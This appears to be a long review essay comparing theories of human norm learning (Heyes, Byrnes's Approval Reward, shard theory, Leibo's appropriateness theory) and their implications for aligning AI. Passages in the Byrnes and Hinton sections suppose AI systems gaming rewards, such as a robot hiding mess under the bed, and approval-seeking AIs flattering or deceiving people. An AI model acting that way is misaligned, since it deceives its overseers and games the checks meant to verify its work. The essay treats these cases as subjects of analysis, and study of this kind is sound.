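The experiments by Partington and colleagues tested the same kind of inference about whom a rule binds. Their two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, shared an island of about 100 inhabitants. In one example, about a third of each group wore a ribbon, and a video identified four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as rule-breakers. If the rule bound everyone, four offenders would be less likely to all come from a small group than from a large one, so the smaller their group, the stronger the evidence that the rule binds only that group.

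The table shows how often people extended the rule to the other group and how often a Bayesian learner with no initial preference would do so. The children took part in only two of the conditions.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Unbiased Bayesian learner | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
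| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

Partington and colleagues attribute the gap to a prior in favour of wide rules. A learner does need this kind of prior, because violations from one group always fit the narrow rule better, so an unbiased learner would never prefer the wide one. But a single prior shared by everyone doesn't fit the adults' answers. It would have to favour the wide rule by about 240 to 1 to produce the 28% in the first row, and it would then produce 99% in the third row, where the actual figure was 48%.

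The adults' judgments look more like a mix of two approaches. If 28% of adults always extended the rule and the rest reasoned like the unbiased learner, the four figures would be 28%, 32%, 49% and 64%, fairly close to the observed ones. Some of those who always extended the rule may have been inattentive. In one judgment in ten in the first condition, adults didn't apply the rule even to another ribbon-wearer from the offenders' own group.

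Partington and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the bias. People may hold a general belief that norms apply to everyone unless they learn otherwise. Or they may favor simple explanations of the evidence, and "no ribbons" is simpler than "no ribbons for Glerks". A preference for simplicity would not be specific to norms.

The differences between ages don't settle whether children learn the bias or start with it. In the 20% condition, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule 66% of the time, and seven- and eight-year-olds 38%. If children learned the bias gradually from the rules they met, it should grow with age, at least at first. It may instead be an early default that experience corrects. But small children spend most of their time in homes and classrooms where many rules apply to everyone present, so they could have learned the bias before age five. Comparing children who grow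 up with different kinds of rules would help distinguish these explanations.

The results are a bigger problem for Chudek and Henrich's argument that people evolved to learn norms along ethnic lines, since no such tendency is needed to explain the results. But the groups were made up of unfamiliar cartoon characters, and people may respond differently to groups they belong to.

### What other researchers object to

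In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes (2022) replies to other researchers' commentaries on her theory. Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews approve of her move from rules to behaviour but doubt that she has got rid of rules, since it is hard to say what people comply with or enforce if not a rule. Heyes answers that compliance is the part of a person's behaviour that other people's reactions maintain. This definition makes norms easier to find in animals. If established vervet monkeys rewarded newcomers for eating what the group eats, or punished them for eating something else, she would count that as implicit norm-following.

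Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, object more generally that researchers in this field should not look for one system or process behind all norms. One person may queue out of habit, tip out of guilt and obey a dress code to protect their reputation, while another does the same things for different reasons. They recommend first identifying patterns of conformity that social pressure maintains, then finding out what sustains each one. Heyes's theory already combines several processes, so it can accommodate much of this objection. But if Westra and Andrews are right, evidence about how children learn to share may not show much about how they learn to queue.

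In *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that Heyes's implicit processes are too simple to explain how norms feel. He imagines talking to a colleague who doesn't know they are about to lose their job. Birch has decided to keep quiet, and speaking up would bring only discomfort and an unpredictable scene, yet the pressure to be honest builds until staying silent feels impossible. Heyes could say that honesty has become automatic with practice, like driving. Birch replies that people can switch off a skill, as a good tennis player does when going easy on a child, but not a norm.

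Heyes admits that she said too little about feelings. She suspects that the pressure in such cases is the ordinary discomfort of conflict, like being unable to decide whether to change queues in a supermarket. She also points out that some skills are involuntary, as when fluent readers can't help reading a word while trying to name the colour of its ink. This weakens Birch's contrast between norms and skills, but it doesn't explain why someone would be honest when every apparent reward favours silence. Conditioned reinforcement might explain it, if honesty has brought enough approval in the past.

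Other critics question whether the learning processes are general. When adults rate a face or a piece of music and then find out that others agree with them, the brain's reward system responds much as it does to food or money. Heyes takes this as evidence that people learn norms the same way they learn anything else. But Vogel and Lockwood (2023), in *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, argue that the same kind of learning can happen in partly separate areas of the brain.

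Vogel and Lockwood describe an experiment in which macaques learned that different images brought juice to themselves, to another monkey or to neither. The macaques came to prefer giving juice to another monkey over giving it to neither. After damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, they kept this preference for familiar images but couldn't form it for new ones, though they could still learn which images brought juice to themselves. Vogel and Lockwood also cite evidence that psychopathic traits go with poorer learning about how to benefit others, but not with poorer learning about one's own rewards. This is a problem for Heyes, who had cited psychopaths' learning difficulties as evidence that morality depends on general learning.

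Heyes accepts the neural findings and says her claim is about how learning works, not where in the brain it happens. The macaque result fits her view fairly well. A preference for giving juice isn't a norm unless other monkeys approve of it or require it, and the brain tissue macaques use to learn about others' rewards probably didn't evolve for human rules. But the finding suggests that some primates have inherited more specialised mechanisms for caring about others' rewards than a general learning process would need. A shared method is also hard to establish, because someone who reasons in detail about an adviser's motives might revise their expectations in the same pattern as someone who just counts how often the advice worked.

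Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) propose a middle position. They agree that children don't inherit machinery for norms, and that culture shapes later thinking about rules. But they think that even toddlers do more than track what is common and what brings rewards, because an early ability to share intentions with others gives them some sense that an action can be correct or incorrect. They add that many experiments on young children's protests controlled for how familiar the actions were.

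Heyes replies that researchers have rarely designed these experiments to test one theory's predictions against those of a named rival. They have rarely tested her own account this way either. She suggests rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does, then seeing whether they protest when a puppet copies the adult, but she reports no such experiment.

Kati Kish Bar-On and Ehud Lamm want Heyes's theory to cover groups more fully. Much of the evidence comes from games played in small, simple and stable groups, whereas norms evolved in groups that were often hierarchical and changeable. They suspect that people's ways of thinking about groups are also a cognitive gadget. Heyes welcomes the idea but says her theory doesn't depend on it. Even if children inherit tendencies to think about groups in certain ways, their explicit thinking about norms could still come from culture.

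The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that there is a gadget and suggests that people may think about norms the same way they think about everything else. Heyes concedes that he may be right. Her best evidence for a distinctive way of thinking comes from research on how people reason about permission and obligation. Most of these studies used a single logic puzzle and Western participants, and specialists still disagree about what they show. If Sterelny is correct, general learning explains even more than Heyes claims, and culture passes on beliefs about norms but no special process for handling them.

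Heyes also concedes that she has no detailed account of how hearing people talk about norms leads a child to think in terms of them. This is the largest gap in her theory, because the theory gives language a crucial role in the change from implicit to explicit norm-following.

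## The case for a built-in social reward

Heyes accepts that children inherit a sensitivity to social rewards. Some alignment researchers believe that norm-following requires such a motive. In their view, a machine could learn every human norm from text and still have no reason to follow any of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about advanced AI, made an early version of the argument in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from an old science-fiction show whose heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain takes the lever that controls this power back to his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they propose raising an AI with loving, occasionally strict parents to make it kind. This works on a baby because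 natural selection has built machinery that responds to it. People overlook the machinery because nearly every child has it, whereas upbringings differ and so seem to fully explain how children turn out.

Yudkowsky compares kindness to fur. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and grow its fur to match. Likewise, becoming kind in response to kindness takes more machinery than simply being kind, so he expects programmers to find it easier to build an AI that is kind however people treat it. A loving upbringing would not change the goal of an AI that wanted only to make paperclips.

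The argument shows that a learner needs something built in to benefit from an upbringing, but not that the built-in part must be specialised. Yudkowsky suggests sending a lizard to college to see how much machinery it takes to absorb a culture, but a lizard would fail partly because it is bad at learning in general. A general learner also doesn't need separate machinery for each environment. A language model can learn French from French text and Korean from Korean text, though nobody built in either language.

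Yudkowsky was also writing about programs in which "apple" was a label that a programmer had typed in and linked to other labels, such as "fruit". Language models learn far more than that about apples. His argument is stronger when applied to motives, since knowing what parents approve of doesn't explain wanting to please them. But he doesn't identify the machinery that makes a child want to please them.

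### How a fixed reward could respond to learned ideas

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has tried to work out what this machinery is. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with more or less random connections and learns about the world from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify, including the reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. An essay about the theory in *Asterisk* magazine describes the Steering Subsystem as a teacher that evolution built inside the same brain as the learner.

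This division creates what Byrnes calls the symbol-grounding problem. Suppose a pupil realises that his teacher thinks he is rude. His cortex learned the concepts of "teacher" and "rude" after birth, and his genes couldn't have specified in advance which neurons would represent them. To the Steering Subsystem, the contents of the cortex are like an enormous database with no labels. Yet the thought makes him feel bad, so something must connect it to his inherited reward function. (The alignment researcher Alex Turner uses the same difficulty to argue for the opposing view.)

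Fear of spiders illustrates Byrnes's solution. The brainstem has a crude inherited detector for small skittering things, which triggers a jolt of alarm. It also draws the person's attention to the spider, so they think about it instead of daydreaming. Another part of the brain learns to predict the alarm from whatever the cortex is representing. After a few spiders, this predictor has linked the alarm to the learned concept of a spider, and its prediction can set off the alarm by itself. The person now jumps when someone says there is a spider behind them, even though the inherited detector has not been triggered.

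Recognizing other people's feelings takes an extra step. Inherited detectors for faces and voices signal that another person is present, and learned predictors trigger the same signal when one merely thinks about someone. Byrnes proposes that this signal also briefly cuts off attention to one's own bodily feelings, so any distress the cortex represents in that fraction of a second is probably the other person's. Predictors that learned from the pupil's own distress can then detect the teacher's. They stop learning during this moment, which keeps them from confusing her feelings with his.

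A further circuit turns this information into a reward. In simplified form, it multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{reward} = \text{arousal} \times \text{friendliness} \times \text{the other person's apparent feeling}$$

Arousal measures how much the encounter seems to matter. Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and the last term is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if they seem displeased. If the pupil likes his teacher (0.8), the moment feels important (1) and she looks upset (−1), the reward is −0.8. If the upset person is instead a bully he dislikes (−0.8), the reward is +0.8, which Byrnes identifies with spite. A passer-by's distress might arouse him so little that he barely reacts.

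This explains why people care how others feel, but not yet why they want approval. Byrnes argues that the circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact or speaks to us, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. The brain therefore learns that it is good when people feel pleased while thinking about us. Byrnes calls this part of the circuit's effect Approval Reward, and it needs no inherited concept of approval.

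Byrnes is confident about the brain's two parts and the learned predictors, but considers the social circuits much more speculative. He still calls the revised version he posted in May 2026, also titled *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a sketch. Asterisk describes the theory as far from validated in its details but cites several findings that fit it. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in regions that Byrnes assigns largely to the Steering Subsystem, and one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes isolation unpleasant and drives mice to seek company. In young songbirds, dopamine signals track how closely a note matches an older bird's song, so a reward can depend on something the animal has learned. These findings make inherited social rewards plausible, but none tests the circuit that is supposed to produce Approval Reward.

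### From approval to norms

Byrnes connects the theory to norms in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). Because the predictors respond to thoughts, a person can get a small dose of Approval Reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. A pupil alone in a classroom may keep his cap off because he pictures his teacher's face. Byrnes thinks people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that they feel it as pride. Knowing that nobody will find out doesn't immediately stop the reaction, just as knowing that a spider is sealed in a box doesn't immediately stop the fear.

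The same reward should make people selective about which norms they adopt. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore or flout the norms of 40-year-olds. In Sripada and Stich's model, children automatically absorb the norms around them. If Byrnes is right, a child should be much more likely to adopt the norms of people she admires than those of other people, even if she sees both followed equally often.

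People can also avoid the sting of disapproval by ignoring their critics, deciding they don't matter or treating them as enemies. Approval Reward can therefore lead someone to drop the friends who object to his behaviour instead of changing the behaviour.

Byrnes explains punishment in a similar way. If a girl's friends admire honesty, she wants them to associate her with it, and criticising a liar helps. But this works only if people already take anger at liars as a sign of honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, punishing a liar would win no approval. Byrnes replies that anger begins for simpler reasons. A girl who wants pizza starts to see her sister as an enemy when the sister's demand for sushi threatens her chance of getting it. People learn that others get angry at what they dislike, and can then display anger themselves to show which side they are on. This account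 of how punishment could start is plausible, but it relies on more than approval, and Byrnes hasn't worked out what turns a friend into an enemy.

To show what is unusual about Approval Reward, Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices a robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them rather than to follow them. If its job is to tidy a bedroom and its owner presses the button when the floor looks clear, pushing everything under the bed earns the same reward as putting it away and takes less time. Even if the robot wanted real tidiness for a while, Byrnes expects it would unlearn this once it found the shortcut.

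The owner presses the button based only on what he sees, whereas Approval Reward depends partly on what a person is thinking. Byrnes says that our own reward function has access to our thoughts, though our friends don't. Someone planning to hide the mess can therefore feel ashamed before touching anything.

Heyes's theory suggests a less bleak outcome for the robot, at least at first. Like her Victorian child, it might come to enjoy the rewarded act itself. But in her theory such learning keeps adjusting to experience, so a clever robot that often got away with shortcuts might still end up as Byrnes predicts. She and Byrnes differ more over what keeps a child honest when alone. Heyes gives a large role to guilt, which depends on having learned through talk to think about rules. Byrnes thinks imagined disapproval can hurt without any such thinking, so he should expect some shame about secret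 misbehaviour in children who can't yet explain the rule they have broken.

Byrnes thinks people inherit a drive that makes them follow norms for their own sake and punish people who don't, but he rejects the nativist idea that evolution gave the mind specialised modules for such tasks. He compares the genome to the code that trains an image classifier. No edit to that code, he argues, could make the trained network misidentify the tyres of one particular model of car, because the code doesn't refer to anything so specific. Similarly, genes could not build Sripada and Stich's acquisition mechanism into a cortex that learns all its concepts from scratch. Byrnes even thinks status is too abstract to be an inherited goal.

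This argument depends on how blank the cortex is at birth. Bencomo and colleagues showed that the starting weights of artificial networks can carry strong biases about what to learn. If genes can arrange some of the cortex's connections in advance, children could inherit more specialised ways of learning. If they can't, Byrnes's view of how children learn norms is closer to Heyes's than to the nativists', though he gives an inherited social motive a larger role than she does.

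### What Byrnes predicts for machines

Byrnes makes different predictions for different kinds of AI. Language models learn largely by imitating people, and people have Approval Reward, so he isn't surprised that the models often behave as if they had it too. Optimists take this behaviour as a sign that alignment may be achievable, while pessimists reply that it is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The models' progress since he made that forecast in 2025 has made it harder to defend.

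He expects AGI to come instead from agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, and he is much more definite that these would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function. Researchers have given artificial agents simpler built-in motives, but nobody knows how to program this one. Even a faithful copy might have different effects in a machine that doesn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, among other people.

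The distinction between these two cases isn't sharp, because post-training increasingly relies on reinforcement learning. If Byrnes is right about the robot, this training could make a model that has picked up approval-like behaviour from text care more about looking good to whatever scores it. His theory doesn't cover how much reinforcement this would take, or whether the habits learned from text would persist.

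Byrnes thinks the answer matters a great deal because human institutions rely on most people wanting to follow norms. He estimates that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce them. That motivation makes it possible, though still hard, to keep most police officers and judges honest and to catch the rest. He expects the figure for future AGIs to be 0%, and he thinks no set of laws could control a large population of capable agents that were always looking for loopholes.

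Byrnes doesn't claim that adding Approval Reward would solve the problem. An AI that wanted human approval might flatter or deceive people to get it. People behave well partly because others of similar power might catch them if they didn't, and a much more powerful AI would have less to fear. He thinks that pride in being honest might still hold in those conditions, but only if the AI's designers set up the motive correctly.

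### Hinton's maternal instincts and LeCun's hardwired objectives

Two of the best-known pioneers of neural networks have also called for built-in motives. In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton urged technology companies to give AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, Hinton argued that people won't be able to keep smarter machines permanently submissive. He used a baby and its mother as his model of a less intelligent being guiding a more intelligent one.

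Hinton has kept making the case. In September 2026, Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI systems' main concern at present is achieving whatever goal they are given, not people's well-being. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he called for developers to build in a lasting concern for people at the Starmus festival in Tenerife on October 20, and that he questioned whether this concern would last in systems that can rewrite their own code.

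A maternal instinct is a different motive from Approval Reward. A mother who cares about a toddler's welfare doesn't follow the toddler's rules, and will take away the scissors however much he objects. Byrnes makes a related point about sympathy. An AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap them to tables and give them heroin against their will. In his account, approval makes people respect each other's wishes as well as each other's happiness. Hinton's proposal might therefore produce an AI that protects people but doesn't follow their norms. It also gives a goal for the instinct but no method for building it, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised in 2008.

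Yann LeCun's proposal is closer to a design. His 2022 paper describes an agent that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. One part of the cost comes from a built-in module that learning can't change, which plays a role similar to pain and hunger in animals. When Hinton made his proposal in August 2025, LeCun responded that it was a simplified version of his own. He wanted AI systems whose architecture lets them act only towards goals that people give them, within built-in guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans.

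Hinton thinks submission will fail, so he and LeCun disagree about one of the main things to build in. LeCun's design also has a symbol-grounding problem. A hardwired module can easily measure a low battery, but to penalise rudeness or cruelty it must recognise them in a model of the world that the agent has learned. Byrnes has proposed how brains might do this, but no one has shown that it works in a machine.

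### Is psychopathy a missing social motive?

Psychopathy offers a partial test of these ideas, because people with the condition often understand norms but seem to care little about them. Byrnes suggests that at least some of them have unusually low arousal. In his circuit, arousal multiplies the reward from other people's feelings but not the reward from food, so these people would feel hunger normally but disapproval only faintly. If he is right, they should learn well from what happens to them but poorly from how others feel.

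The psychologist James Blair has produced evidence that fits both this account and a rival one. In a 1997 study, Blair and colleagues measured how much prisoners' palms sweated as they looked at pictures. Psychopaths reacted less than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures, which looks like a specifically social deficit. But in later work, Blair argued that psychopathy involves a broader difficulty in learning which things lead to reward or punishment. In a task where participants learn which numbers win points and which lose them, psychopaths keep choosing the losing numbers more often than other people do, even though the task involves no faces, feelings or norms.

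If Blair's later account is correct, psychopaths may not lack an inherited social reward. A child usually learns not to hit partly because the victim's tears are unpleasant, and a child who learns poorly from anything unpleasant will learn less from tears too. Heyes interprets such learning difficulties this way.

The difficulty may be narrower, though. In 1986, Joseph Newman and David Kosson found that psychopaths did worse than other prisoners when a task involved both rewards and punishments, but just as well when it involved only punishments. Psychopaths may be able to learn from punishment but overlook it while pursuing a reward. The findings on psychopathic traits that Vogel and Lockwood raised against Heyes also support Byrnes, since people with those traits had a deficit only in learning to benefit others. But a pattern in people with some of the traits may not hold for people with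 the full condition.

Psychopaths seem less impaired in their knowledge of norms than in their motivation to follow them. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners to pick out the acts that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and those with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. So a person can learn what a society forbids without acquiring the usual motive to obey, the combination Byrnes fears in machines. But this doesn't show whether the motive is inherited or whether most people learn it from ordinary rewards and punishments.

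The two explanations may even be the same, since Byrnes also suggested in 2024 that arousal might make all good things feel better and all bad things feel worse, not just social ones. Low arousal would then weaken learning from lost points as well as from other people's tears. To separate a missing social motive from poor general learning, researchers would need to find out how many psychopaths learn normally from their own losses but hardly at all from someone else's disappointment. If most do, an inherited social reward becomes a more convincing explanation of why other people follow norms, but if most learn poorly from both, psychopathy gives Byrnes little support.

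## The case for learning values from simple rewards and human text

Byrnes's theory requires an intricate circuit to connect inherited rewards with learned ideas. Other alignment researchers start from the same difficulty but are more hopeful. They argue that if genes can't specify values in detail, human values must grow out of simple rewards and experience, and a machine's values might grow the same way.

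### Why genes can't point to a learned concept

Alex Turner made this argument in 2022 by comparing the genome to a team of engineers who want an AI to value trees. The engineers expect the AI to learn a good concept of a tree, and they would like to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. But they can't write code to read that number before training, because they can't know which parts of the network will represent trees. For the same reason, genes can't specify before birth a circuit that fires whenever the child thinks about death.

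Turner thinks this rules out many things that nativists might want to build in, such as a circuit that detects when we think someone is scamming us and makes us want to punish them, or one that detects when we think someone outranks us. Genes can still specify responses to raw sensations, because signals from the eyes and tongue arrive at predictable places. For example, a baby could inherit a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. Turner concludes that most of what we inherit is fairly simple, such as general learning systems, their settings in different parts of the brain, and basic rewards.

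Turner doubts that an inherited circuit could find the concept of a person by its usual location in the brain. The brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so such a circuit would miss the concept in theirs, yet they care about other people too. His estimates of the chance that genes have access to several concepts of this kind have ranged from 3% to 8% over time.

The argument does not rule out indirect genetic influence. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow the first large moving thing it sees, rather than a concept of its mother. That thing is usually her, and the gosling learns to recognise her and keeps following her. Byrnes's account of how people come to fear spiders also relies on a crude inherited signal that coincides with the right concept while the brain is learning. He and Turner therefore agree that genes can't directly specify learned concepts. They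 disagree about how intricate the inherited rewards must be and whether AI developers need to copy them.

### How a value could grow from a reward

Later in 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed shard theory. *Shard Theory*, a later review, retells their example of a baby who likes juice. Sugar on her tongue triggers an inherited reward, and her brain strengthens whatever activity led up to it, such as grabbing a juice pouch, so she is more likely to grab the next pouch she sees. Later she gets the reward after crawling to look for a pouch, and later still after working out where one might be, so her brain strengthens those steps too. Eventually she makes plans to get juice, using a concept of juice that her genes could not have specified.

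In shard theory, a person's values are a large collection of shards, which are learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. When the friend is nearby again, the person is more inclined to spend time with them.

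This is close to Heyes's explanation of how a child comes to follow a norm for its own sake, and both require smiles to be rewarding already. But shard theory puts more weight on what the learner was thinking about when the reward came. The baby comes to want juice rather than the reward signal in her brain. Byrnes's robot, which gets a reward when its owner sees a clear floor, might likewise come to want tidy rooms if it was thinking about tidiness when the rewards came. But if it also discovers that pushing toys under the bed earns a reward, training will strengthen that plan too. The theory gives some hope for the robot's early training, but shortcuts would still need to be caught.

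### What this might mean for AI

Belrose (2023) argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that simple rewards might instil values in an AI with human-level abilities, since they do so reliably in people. Almost everyone develops empathy for friends, parental feelings and a desire for revenge, even though the rewards behind these motives must be simple enough for genes to encode and are easy to fool.

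Belrose thinks AI developers also have two advantages. First, they already use reward functions, learned from data, that are far too detailed to fit in the genome. Second, parents can only influence a child's brain from outside, through example, praise and punishment, whereas a training algorithm directly adjusts the connections in a network. Belrose therefore writes that for AIs, "we are the innate reward system".

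Pope gave another reason to learn from the human case in a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. We can't list everything that matters about human values and train an AI on each item, so he thinks it is safer to copy the process that produces those values. He compares this to copying a painting by hand instead of photographing it. The photograph will match the colours better, but the hand-made copy is more likely to reproduce things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the paint.

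Pope thinks developers are already copying much of the process. The brain learns mostly by predicting its next sensory inputs, and a language model learns mostly by predicting text. In both cases, a smaller amount of learning from rewards then shapes how the learner uses its knowledge.

But his analogy also supports Byrnes. Inherited social rewards are part of the process that produces human values. An AI developer who leaves them out is like a copyist who doesn't know which paints the artist used, and the resulting AI may lack something important that nobody thought to check for.

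### The objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory treats the newborn mind as too much of a blank slate. His evidence comes from studies of twins and adopted children, which estimate the heritability of a trait:

$$\text{heritability} = \frac{\text{variation due to genetic differences}}{\text{total variation in the population}}$$

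A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49. The home that siblings share usually made little difference. Miller cites evidence that moral intuitions and religiosity are heritable too, and puts the heritability of political values at about 0.4. He argues that if genes only set up a few simple rewards before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates. But one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.

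Pope replied that he had always expected genes to explain about half the variation in values, and that shard theory is about how genes have this effect. Two children in the same classroom may differ in how much a frown upsets them, how curious they are or how quickly they learn, and so take different lessons from the same scolding.

Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing, has a similar explanation for why heritability rises with age. Someone whose inherited rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing can't become an authoritarian until she hears the arguments for authoritarianism. As she gets older, she meets more people and ideas and has more chances to find the ones that suit her. Genes can also change the rewards later in life, as they do at puberty.

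Miller's own examples suggest that genes often work indirectly. He lists compulsive internet use among heritable behaviours. Natural selection can't have built a circuit for detecting the internet, so genes must affect this behaviour through something more general, such as impulsiveness. They could affect people's sense of justice in the same way.

Heritability is also the wrong measure for much of this dispute, because it only concerns differences between people. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but the heritability of finger number is low because accidents cause many of the exceptions. If all children inherited the same mechanism for learning norms, twin studies would not detect it.

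Miller asks why genes couldn't build values, since they build hearts and retinas without access to the finished organ. But a heart grows in much the same place and form in everyone, while the concept of a teacher depends on a child's experience.

His other argument, that brain imaging shows genetic influence throughout the cortex, is harder to dismiss. It challenges Turner and Pope's assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random. Byrnes accepts that genes lay out the cortex's large-scale wiring, much as designers lay out the layers of an artificial network, and thinks only the fine connections start out random. This layout could make some patterns easier to learn than others, but the imaging doesn't show whether norms are among them.

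### A short reward function that nobody knows

Pope and Belrose made their case in an essay, "AI is easy to control", where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) agrees with them that human social drives are fairly simple. He guesses that the part related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of code to describe. But nobody knows what those lines are, so he doesn't find their small number reassuring.

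Byrnes has also used AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games, to show how much the choice of reward function matters. In chess, it learns extremely complicated preferences about board positions from a simple reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If programmers swapped the signs, the same network would become very good at losing.

Reward functions trained on human ratings also differ from our inherited drives. Byrnes contrasts an adult's sense of humour with the inherited drive behind laughter, which he thinks depends on hormones and signals in the hypothalamus. A reward function trained on ratings can capture something about which jokes adults find funny, but very little about that drive. Rewarding an AI for what adults prefer may still work well, but the success of inherited drives in children is not evidence that it will, because the two kinds of reward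 are so different.

This dispute depends partly on how many simple reward functions would produce decent values in a capable learner. If many would, developers don't need to get the details exactly right. Evolution probably wouldn't have found a suitable function if such functions were very rare, which is one reason for optimism. However, many social animals have simple inherited rewards, and none of them follow norms as people do. These animals are also much worse than people at learning from each other, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter either.

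In the later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes still describes writing code that leads to good social motives as an unsolved problem.

He also complained that the joint essay used evidence from language models to draw conclusions about AI in general. Belrose replied that the argument covers any AI whose connections developers can adjust directly. But direct access helps developers only if they know what to aim for, since training adjusts the connections towards whatever the reward function scores highly.

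### Learning from what people have written

With language models, developers may not need to write a reward function for norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a problem that safety researchers posed in 2016. A cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, because somebody probably wants it back. Researchers expected difficulty writing a reward function that covered all such common sense. A language model has already learned the difference from text, and its user can tell it to act as a human janitor would.

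People constantly write about what they approve and disapprove of, in advice columns, complaints about neighbours and court judgments. Language models seem to learn most of what people like from pretraining on this material. When developers later train a reward model to predict human ratings, they often make only a small addition to a pretrained language model.

Pretraining also offers an answer to the worry that a machine could know every norm and have no reason to follow any. As Byrnes points out, a base model outputs the text it expects to see, so it has no obvious gap between expecting something and wanting it. A person can predict that a passer-by will return a lost wallet without returning one themselves, but when a base model writing the passer-by's part makes that prediction, the character returns the wallet. If the model is controlling a robot, the prediction could become an action.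 This requires no social reward, but the model would just as readily write a thief who keeps the wallet.

### Do people decide this way too?

Leibo and colleagues propose that human decisions work in much the same way. They model a person as answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The answer to the last question is the action. In simplified notation,

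$$a \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \text{memories},\ \text{observations},\ \text{answers to the first two questions})$$

Here $p$ is a network that predicts how a sequence will continue, and the person's action $a$ is a sample from its predictions. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The network will probably predict that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana this time. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she will probably avoid them elsewhere too. With enough repetition, the network learns the rule, and she avoids apples without having to recall why.

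In this theory, norms come from sanctioning, which includes any word or action that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative if people across a large community, including strangers, conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternatives. Which behaviours they sanction is partly arbitrary. Heyes similarly defines compliance as behaviour that other people's reactions maintain, but she explains the effect of those reactions through reward, which Leibo and colleagues leave out of their theory.

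They don't argue that reward-based theories fail to fit the evidence. A good enough predictor can imitate a reward-seeker, because if it reads that the goal of a game is to score points, it will predict moves that score points. They prefer their own theory because it is simpler and also explains where tastes come from. A man who remembers many happy hours listening to Mongolian folk music may conclude that he is the sort of person who likes it, and then choose it again. A theory that starts from fixed preferences needs extra assumptions to explain how his behaviour could have created a preference.

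But the theory is simple partly because Leibo and colleagues assume that the network has already been through something like pretraining and has social common sense. That may be reasonable for adults, but the dispute about children is over how they acquire this common sense. The theory also doesn't explain why a child's first scolding should discourage him. Seeing a classmate take off his cap also doesn't show a boy's brain which signals to send to his own arm. Byrnes argues that people therefore imitate each other only when they want to, because of what has rewarded them in the past, and that human imitation works quite differently from a language model's.

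The theory fits base models better than it fits children, since base models are pretrained predictors and get no reward for good behaviour. It suggests that whether a model follows a norm depends on the kind of situation it infers it is in and the character it is playing. Leibo and colleagues accordingly describe jailbreaks, in which users talk a model into breaking its rules, as the model forgetting its part.

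They also warn that appropriate conduct isn't always good conduct. Many societies once considered slavery appropriate, and models learn from their writings too. Norms also vary by setting, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may not suit one for a kindergarten. Text can teach a model the norms of many communities, but someone still has to decide which ones it should follow.

### The authors' priors are in the text

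People's priors, whatever they are, shape the text they write, so a model's success with norms after training on that text reveals little about how children acquire them. People would write the same complaints about cheats whether they inherited their resentment or learned it, and a model can learn to write similar complaints in either case. A psychologist who thought there was a 70% chance that people inherit mechanisms for norms should keep that estimate after reading the model's output, because nativists and Heyes would both have predicted it.

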